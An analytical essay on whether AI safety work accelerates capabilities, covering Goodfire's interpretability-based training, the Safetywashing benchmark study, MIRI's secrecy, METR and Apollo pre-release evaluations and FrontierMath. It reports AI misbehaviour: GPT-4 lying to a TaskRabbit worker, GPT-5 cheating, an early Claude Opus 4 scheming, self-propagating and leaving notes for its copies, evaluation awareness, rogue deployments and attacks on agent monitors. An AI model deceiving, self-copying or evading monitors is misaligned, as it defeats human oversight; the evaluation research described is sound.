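Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model, often hoping to catch one that deceives its users. Their findings can also help people build better models. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came after it. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test of this ability when they designed H3, an alternative to the transformer. H3 didn't replace the transformer, so this spillover was small, but the Anthropic researchers couldn't have known that when they published.

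Goodfire, a San Francisco company, wants to build a business on such uses. It had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its post *Our Series B*. Two of its researchers came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Lee Sharkey co-founded Apollo and was its chief strategy officer, according to his profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Dan Braun was Apollo's lead engineer, according to his page on The Org.

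The dispute began with a plan to use interpretability during training. At present, a model learns everything its training data implies, whether or not developers want it to. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that practises arithmetic on text in pirate-speak and gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each training update into parts, labels them in ordinary language, and wants to let developers keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate-speak. It expects the technique to help with alignment and let models learn more from each example.

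Getting a model to learn more from the same data is a capability gain by any definition, and Goodfire advertises it as one. Reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models present as facts, counts as both safety and capability work. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes open models, described how Goodfire had used its training tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test fixes that kept the broader capability gains. So it is fair to call some of Goodfire's work capabilities research, although there is no public evidence that it has sped up the arrival of a frontier model.

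Most critics worry instead that training a model against a tool such as a lie detector can destroy the means of checking the result. If researchers train a model until the detector stops going off, the model may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to lie in a way that the detector misses, and researchers can't tell which from the detector. Safety researchers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". In the forum discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, one participant argued that selecting parts of an update doesn't avoid the problem, because the training pressure moves to the parts that nobody understands.

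To reduce hallucinations, Goodfire used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a statement is invented. It ran the probe on a copy of the model that read the answers but didn't change during training. The model could earn a better score only by writing different answers, since changing its internal activity alone had no effect on the copy. Goodfire says that hallucinations fell and that the probe still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens. This is encouraging evidence that the method works for hallucinations, but a model that was trying to deceive its developers might respond differently.

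*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet knows how easily such training breaks the tools used to read those internals, and that researchers should find out. Developers already train on a model's answers, which are also an imperfect sign of what developers want. The researcher considers near-term use in frontier models unlikely because it would complicate the labs' training systems. One critic replied that he could make the necessary changes in a few days at most. Another objected that labs put the burden of proof in the wrong place, since they tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it does damage.

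They also disagreed about who would buy the technique. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, said frontier labs were highly unlikely to be among its main customers. He would endorse using the technique in a frontier training run only after finding a strong solution to the problem of independent checks. The DeepMind researcher agreed about the customers and doubted that a lab would pay much more than $25 million for work it could repeat itself. A sceptic expected Goodfire to end up working for a frontier lab anyway, because one would buy the company.

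In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than 200 times the DeepMind researcher's figure. Altman had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. The sceptic's prediction now looks more reasonable, although OpenAI had only explored a purchase and may have wanted the company for safety, better training or both.

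Goodfire is also one of four outside assessors of OpenAI's models, along with Apollo, METR and the research group Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed all four choices but complained that they wouldn't have the employee-level access Altman had promised. An assessor has a conflict of interest if the company it assesses might buy it, though OpenAI's rules for the programme do cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

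Apollo bears little responsibility for any of this. It employed Sharkey and Braun, but both had already worked on AI research elsewhere, and Sharkey had studied interpretability at Conjecture. They could have joined Goodfire or a lab without working at Apollo.

### Measuring the overlap

Habryka and Christiano were guessing, as were most people who argued about whether a line of research counts as safety or capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which itself builds benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). They asked whether benchmarks presented as safety tests actually measure how capable a model is in general.

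They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation in scores, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

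Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means both rankings put the models in the same order, and 0% means the rankings are unrelated. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They repeated this with the amount of computation used in training, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models.

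Benchmarks of human preferences matter most for the argument about RLHF. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, and a language model grades the answers. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote on which is better.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

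For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues call anything under 40% low. So a benchmark of "alignment with human preferences" is much like another capability test. A company can raise its alignment score by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability, and recommend that anyone who publishes a new one report its correlation with capability.

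These figures don't show that safety research made the models more capable. A bigger training run improves a model's mathematics and also makes people like its answers more, so the two scores would rise together even without alignment research. Critics of RLHF need evidence that alignment work itself raises capability. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a field of research is useless for safety, because the benchmark may miss the rare and serious failures that the researchers care about. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test could be independent of capability and still measure nothing worth knowing.

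The sample is also small. If the 26 models were independent, the margin of error around a correlation of 62% would run from roughly 30% to 80%, so the true Chatbot Arena correlation could be low by the paper's own standard. Many of the models were closely related, which makes the uncertainty larger.

Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which haven't had the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models. This fits Christiano's view, in his dispute with Habryka, that the strength of the underlying model mattered more than the training added afterward, though the base models may have been much larger than the chat models they outscored.

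A better test of spillover would compare the general ability of two copies of the same model, one with the safety technique and one without. The InstructGPT study came close, but its main result measured which answers people preferred. Even a perfect comparison would measure only the size of the improvement. Estimating how many days the technique brought AI forward would also require estimating how soon other researchers would have found it.

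### Keeping results secret

A group that worries about spillover can stop publishing. In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, explained that it was trying to clear up basic confusions about ideas such as optimization, and that nobody could tell what the work would lead to. He compared the possible results to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and lower limit for each number, so that users know how large the error can be. It doesn't make calculations faster, and its inventor could safely have told everyone about it. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat, but it was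 central to the discovery of programs that can. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI many years later.

Some of the other reasons concerned MIRI's own work. Its researchers said that they shied away from ideas when they hadn't yet thought through the dangers, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Writing for outsiders also took time. Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas, and pointed out that AI researchers weren't using MIRI's earlier theories. But work that nobody uses can't have sped up AI much either. Soares answered that such effects might take five or ten years to appear.

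Soares said he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback from other scientists, and be less help to researchers elsewhere. Donors would also find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money. He thought the policy had become workable because MIRI was less short of funds than before and outreach no longer seemed to be its main strength relative to other groups.

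Donors soon had little way to judge MIRI's research. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 a great year in which research had "continued apace". Readers could verify that MIRI had hired three more researchers, but they had to take its word about the research itself. Soares and Yudkowsky later came to feel that their alignment research had failed, and by 2024 MIRI had turned to policy and public outreach. If outside experts had been able to read the work, they might have noticed earlier that it was failing, or found something in it worth saving.

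The policy's benefits are equally hard to judge. If any of MIRI's unpublished ideas would have made AI more powerful, keeping it secret may have been the most useful thing the institute did in those years. Otherwise, the policy protected nobody. Outsiders can't tell which is true, so they can't credit MIRI with preventing acceleration, just as they can't judge its research.

Secrecy would have done even less to keep RLHF out of commercial products. OpenAI's safety researchers developed the method inside the organization that later sold products built with it. If they had never published a paper, Google and Anthropic might have taken longer to catch up, but OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike a nonprofit without products, a safety team at a frontier lab can hardly keep an idea from every AI company, because its employer is one.

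## Outside evaluations before a model's release

METR and Apollo Research test new AI models for the companies that build them, often in the last weeks before a launch. They cannot stop the launch, so critics mainly accuse them of legitimacy harm, meaning that their involvement can make a launch look better supervised than it is.

### What evaluators see and what they can publish

METR was called ARC Evals until December 2023, when it left the Alignment Research Center. Its researchers give a model tools, such as a computer for running programs, and set it tasks in software engineering or AI research to measure how much it can do without human help. In one of Apollo's tests for deception, a model working on an assignment finds a memo saying that its developers will soon replace it, and it has the means to overwrite its successor with a copy of itself. The researchers observe what the model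 does and whether it later lies about its actions.

The company decides whether to release the model, and it also decides which version the evaluators get, when and for how long. Evaluators promise secrecy in return for access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename. These rules help persuade companies to share unreleased models, but they also mean that outsiders might never hear about an evaluation that a company cut short.

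ARC Evals tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, to see whether the model could copy itself to other computers, get money and avoid being shut down. In the best-known test, the model messaged a worker on the site TaskRabbit for help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers concluded that the versions they tested couldn't do all three tasks. But they couldn't train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts. OpenAI disclosed both limits when it launched GPT-4 and added that taking part in the testing was not an endorsement of its plans.

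In 2024, METR wrote, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It called its work on them informal pilots or research collaborations and said it hadn't had enough access for a proper evaluation. A confidentiality agreement covered all of the work, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect the release.

OpenAI gave METR more information in 2025, when METR examined whether GPT-5 could greatly speed up AI research, survive outside its developer's control, or sabotage its developer's work. This time METR could read the model's written reasoning, and it used another AI to search that reasoning for signs of trouble. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the search helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered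 an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters that could make the results misleading and that METR could not easily check itself.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways. It gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the launch, which would have left little time to act on a bad result. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published version. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what METR had removed, including details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions.

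METR has continued to test models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 that September. But since January 2025 it has argued that such tests aren't enough, because a model can do damage inside the company before its release. By November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR (2025) was planning assessments of whole companies. It carried out the first one in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let it use their most capable internal models. It found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

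| METR's work | What it could examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, before March 2023 | Early versions of the model | METR had no right to disclose findings |
| GPT-5, mid-2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Their best internal models and non-public information | Companies could redact their own information or leave silently, but could not veto the report |
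| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |

Companies have not steadily given up control over outside evaluations. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

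### The case for giving up on evaluations

In 2026 an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued on LessWrong that evaluations do more harm than good. The adviser wanted them to receive no more money or attention, and thought it plausible that they should stop altogether. The adviser suggested that people who fund or carry out evaluations move to ControlAI, or work with MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI. The adviser has a stake in the outcome, since ControlAI and METR draw on the same small pool of donors and staff, but readers can check most of the argument without relying on the adviser's word.

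A bad test result prevents nothing unless somebody has to act on it. In its published case for evaluations, Apollo assumes regulations that require outside audits and a response to worrying findings. The adviser says that no such regulations exist, so a company can receive a warning and release the model anyway.

Readers replied that AI laws do exist, and named the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and laws in Texas and South Korea. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it doesn't require them to invite any. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes further and commits them to outside evaluations of their most capable models, with some exceptions. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models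 itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. So the adviser's claim is too strong for Europe and about right for the United States. Even in Europe, the Commission decides, and a finding by METR or Apollo is only evidence it might use.

Another reply was that regulation needs working evaluators before it can require anyone to use them. If legislators also had to invent the tests, they would need more political support and would probably write vaguer rules. If evaluators are already working, a law mainly has to make voluntary cooperation mandatory. METR has put some effort into this. It gives technical help to the European AI Office, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety. It also helped define the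 safety policies that companies adopted from 2023, and California later required large developers to write similar ones. That last example also supports the adviser, who pointed out that METR had described such policies as a first step for companies, not something designed for policymakers.

The adviser also thinks that evaluations take money and people away from campaigns for stronger laws. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But donors who support technical research might not fund political campaigns, and an engineer who is good at testing models may be a poor lobbyist. If a fifth of that money would otherwise have gone to campaigns, the campaigns lost about $14 million. Nobody knows the true fraction, and the adviser doesn't estimate it.

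### Who has to prove what

The adviser also argues that the burden of proof should fall on companies. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so companies should have to show that their research won't kill everyone before they continue. Evaluators instead let development go ahead unless a third party can show that a particular model is dangerous, and they spend donors' and taxpayers' money trying to show it.

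One reader answered that the law, not METR, puts the burden there. A product is usually legal until legislators decide otherwise, and American drug regulation took decades to reverse this. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required proof that a drug works. The comparison explains why evaluators work under the rules they have, but those drug laws came after public outrage, which a reassuring test result would tend to calm.

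The best evidence for the adviser's position is a review METR published in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had to make the case and METR only had to judge it, which is close to the arrangement the adviser wants. METR (2026) found the case inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and it had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

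METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests showed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. This is a sensible way to estimate risk, but it meant that METR supplied the evidence missing from Anthropic's case. Under the adviser's rule, Anthropic would have had to stop until it could supply that evidence itself.

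### Dependence, friendship and silence

Evaluators need AI companies more than the companies need them, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. The adviser says unnamed insiders reported that fear of losing access kept them from criticizing AI companies in public. Anonymous reports are hard to assess, but METR has admitted part of the problem.

METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that good relations with the four companies it worked with affected how it designed the project. It let any company drop out without the public being told, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer or regulator might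 have found these the most useful part of the report. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies couldn't block the final report, but a reader can't tell how much milder it is than one by an evaluator with a legal right of access.

The adviser also lists personal connections. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of Apollo's founders went to Goodfire, and Open Philanthropy funded both Apollo and OpenAI. The head of safety at the US government's AI institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Critics of the post called this guilt by association. The two had shared the house nine years earlier, and people who understand advanced AI have usually worked at an AI company, much as financial regulators have often worked in banks.

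The adviser replied that the ties can be evidence of bias without proving it, and that they had made moves such as Karnofsky's to Anthropic predictable. This is partly fair, but counting an evaluator's former colleagues can't show whether it softened a finding, and the adviser doesn't identify a finding that friendship changed. Job offers are a more practical concern. During METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. An evaluator can manage conflicts it knows about, but it can't do much about staff who hope for an offer later.

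Finally, the adviser says that people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent. The evidence is a set of Google searches for "extinction", which found no results on the website of Britain's AI Security Institute, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. These counts mostly reflect word choice, since METR writes about "catastrophic risk", "loss of control" and rogue AI agents, terms that shouldn't reassure a careful reader. The claim that the silence reassures officials is based on the adviser's own conversations with them.

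A reader of the post offered a better version of this argument. Suppose an official who knows little about AI asks whether a model can help build a weapon, and the evaluator truthfully answers, "Not yet." The official may relax, and later wish that someone had pressed the point. An accurate answer about this year's model can mislead someone who needs to prepare for the next one. METR has partly responded to this danger by saying, in its report on the four companies, that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

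### Has an evaluation ever changed a release?

The adviser believes that no outside evaluation has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before its release. There is no public case of a company cancelling a launch because of an evaluation by METR or Apollo. But evaluators have objected to unreleased models, and one of those models changed before it came out.

In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. In Apollo's tests the model tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic released a later version in May, saying that the early one had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions and that this had since been largely fixed. Anthropic had also found this fault in its own tests, so it might have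 made the same changes without Apollo. It ran similar tests of its own on the final version but didn't repeat Apollo's exact tests, so outsiders had to trust Anthropic that the problem Apollo found was gone.

Apollo has also declined to offer reassurance. It received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the launch in February 2026. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about how the model would behave outside the tests without many more experiments. Anthropic reported this and launched the model on schedule. Apollo's honesty limited any false reassurance, but it evidently didn't get Apollo more time.

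Evaluators have had more influence on what companies write and how they supervise their own AI. Anthropic shared drafts of a 2025 report on sabotage with METR, and both the company's report and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) changed during the review. METR warned at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the process. In 2026, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the system in use, though METR hasn't verified this. Repairs like these may prevent accidents, but they aren't included in the adviser's count of blocked launches.

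### METR at Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace, which was the threshold in its safety policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim on 14 August. METR had started work at Anthropic two days earlier and was given a private version of the report to read.

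Anthropic was less confident in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That is 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic's public statement was technically defensible, but it understated how close the company was to the threshold.

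Readers waited 12 weeks for the correction, until METR published its findings on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also published a broader study that day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on that study, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models.

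The study's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR estimated about twice the earlier pace and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work is uncertain.

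METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. They guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this information could speed up other developers. That concern is serious for anyone who counts acceleration as a harm, but withholding the information also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss and acknowledged that the public has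 to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic or supported its claim to be a safety-minded company.

The episode counts against the idea that evaluators exist to make companies look good. METR used access from Anthropic to show that Anthropic's public account was misleading, while admitting that it could lose access in future for criticizing redactions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

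Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, and 20 days later it paused the general release of new advanced models. METR's work may have prompted either decision, but the timing doesn't prove it. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected of future models, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. Still, a company preparing to sell shares would have found it harder to keep saying "not yet" after a published estimate of two. Investors could also have read the correction before the shares went on sale.

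### Who was reassured?

Companies do use evaluators to show that they are careful. In May 2023, two months after the launch of GPT-4, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI brought in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing a new system. A senator could easily have taken this to include ARC Evals, the group best known for testing GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. A year later the group, by then called METR, stated that it had not audited the model. Altman's testimony is the clearest case of a company giving lawmakers a stronger impression of outside supervision than the evaluators' work justified, though OpenAI's launch document had described the limits of that work accurately.

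Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received desks, equipment and access to internal tools, but that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

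Journalists have relied on METR, though not always to a company's benefit. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, called METR an "independent monitoring group", which suggests more authority than METR has, but the story reported alarming news. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, which is the kind of credit the adviser objects to. He also called the situation grim and supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence.

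To show legitimacy harm, a critic would need to find a decision that became laxer because an evaluator was involved. For example, a legislator might drop a testing requirement after hearing that METR already does the testing, or a hospital might buy a model without checking it because Apollo had checked it. Minutes of a company meeting might show that executives approved a risky launch because they could cite an outside report. The critics cite no such decision. Most such decisions would leave little public trace, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence against the harm than it would be if legislators and executives routinely published their reasons.

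Voluntary agreements are the most promising place to look. In 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If officials accepted that promise in place of a binding rule they would otherwise have made, then having willing evaluators helped the companies avoid regulation. If officials would not have made a binding rule anyway, the accord gave the public somewhat more outside scrutiny than it would have had.

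If METR refused to take part in such arrangements, Anthropic would still have other outside evaluators to name. It already works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was talking to several other organizations. Without METR, Anthropic might have lost some credibility with AI safety researchers, who know how these evaluators differ. Customers and legislators who don't know this would probably have found Accenture's name just as reassuring. It is also far from certain that Accenture would have published the 1.97.

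## Benchmarks and measurements that developers can use

Measurements used to warn the public about AI can also help the companies that build it. A developer can use a good test to find out which of two ways of training a model works better. If a program can grade the answers, the developer can also train the model on the test by rewarding each correct answer. Showing investors a chart of rising scores can help persuade them to pay for the next model.

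Critics have raised these worries about FrontierMath, a mathematics test from Epoch AI, and about METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in terms of how long tasks take humans. Both became famous, but their fame is much easier to document than any use of them in training.

### What OpenAI bought from Epoch

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When Epoch announced the test in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. A few hours earlier, Epoch had added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

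That was the first public sign that OpenAI had paid for the test. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reported that an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong in January that mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finishing that set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

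Epoch hasn't published the price. A forum user drew on job adverts and the fees paid per problem to estimate the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million, which is very little for OpenAI.

The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November launch and got permission just before the o3 announcement. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) admits that Epoch told only those who asked. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, so many reasonably assumed that no AI company would see their work.

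Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized and said Epoch should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. Epoch has since promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them and name the funders from the start. The promise came too late for Tier 4, a set of even harder problems that OpenAI had already commissioned.

These concessions settle the complaint about honesty. A mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI was misled even if his problem never improved a model. Epoch has conceded nothing about whether FrontierMath sped up AI, which is a separate question.

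### Did FrontierMath make OpenAI's models better?

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about this when his article appeared. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all". Mathematicians had started writing the problems only about three months before the o3 announcement, which makes his claim plausible but isn't evidence about whether OpenAI used the data for later models.

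Outsiders can look for signs of memorization by comparing a model's results on problems OpenAI has seen with its results on the rest. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the Nobel-winning economist Romer objected that the planned comparison was too weak, because OpenAI would still see the 50 problems set aside for it and lack only the solutions. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is serious because, if each problem takes an expert a day, OpenAI could have hired people to solve all 50 for 50 days' pay.

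Epoch does not share 20 of the Tier 4 problems with anyone, which partly addresses his point. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which covers a model from March 2026.

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | What OpenAI can see | GPT-5.2 Pro solved | GPT-5.4 Pro solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
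| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Problems and solutions | not reported | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Problems only | not reported | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Problems and solutions | 18% | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Nothing | 50% | 55% |

A model that had memorized the solutions should do better on the shared problems. On Tier 4 both models did much worse on them, and Epoch concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting, which means learning particular answers instead of a general skill. But the held-out Tier 4 problems may happen to be easier, which could hide a small benefit from having seen the shared ones. On Tiers 1–3 GPT-5.4 Pro did ten percentage points better on the shared problems, but only 53 problems were held out, so the margin of error runs from about 5 points worse to 25 points better.

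The comparison can't detect the use that worried the critics most, which is choosing between training methods by their FrontierMath scores. If OpenAI kept the method that produced the highest-scoring model, that model would really be better at mathematics, so it would also do better on problems OpenAI had never seen. Owning the test makes this kind of selection much easier, since a company can run it hundreds of times instead of waiting for Epoch to grade a finished model.

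Critics on the forum thought that most of the harm would come from such tests on small experimental models. In 2024 FrontierMath's problems were probably too hard for those tests to be useful. A model that solves 2% of 290 problems gets about six right. Raising its score by a quarter would add one or two correct answers, which a researcher couldn't distinguish from luck. For a model that solves 25%, the same relative improvement would add about 18, so FrontierMath became a better guide as models improved. By then OpenAI had plenty of other hard mathematics to test them on.

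OpenAI used the test for publicity. The critic Gary Marcus told Meyer's colleague that the presentation of o3 was designed to make OpenAI look closer to AGI than it was. When customers got o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured its score at about 10%. The released model was a different version from the one demonstrated, so the lower score doesn't prove that the 25% reported in December was false. But people who had read the December figure were buying a weaker model.

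The test also contained many errors. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the total. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an audit of the FrontierMath data among its work for OpenAI that year. Models did considerably better on the corrected version, and Anthropic's Fable 5 led, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic beat OpenAI on OpenAI's own test problems without having OpenAI's access, so the access doesn't seem to have given OpenAI a lasting lead in mathematics.

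OpenAI could probably have made a similar test without Epoch by hiring mathematicians itself, but Epoch's reputation would have been harder to replace. Some of the mathematicians thought they were helping a nonprofit watch for dangerous progress, and might have turned OpenAI down or asked for more money. If OpenAI would have needed three extra months to find replacements, Epoch saved it three months on one test and sped up AI development as a whole by far less.

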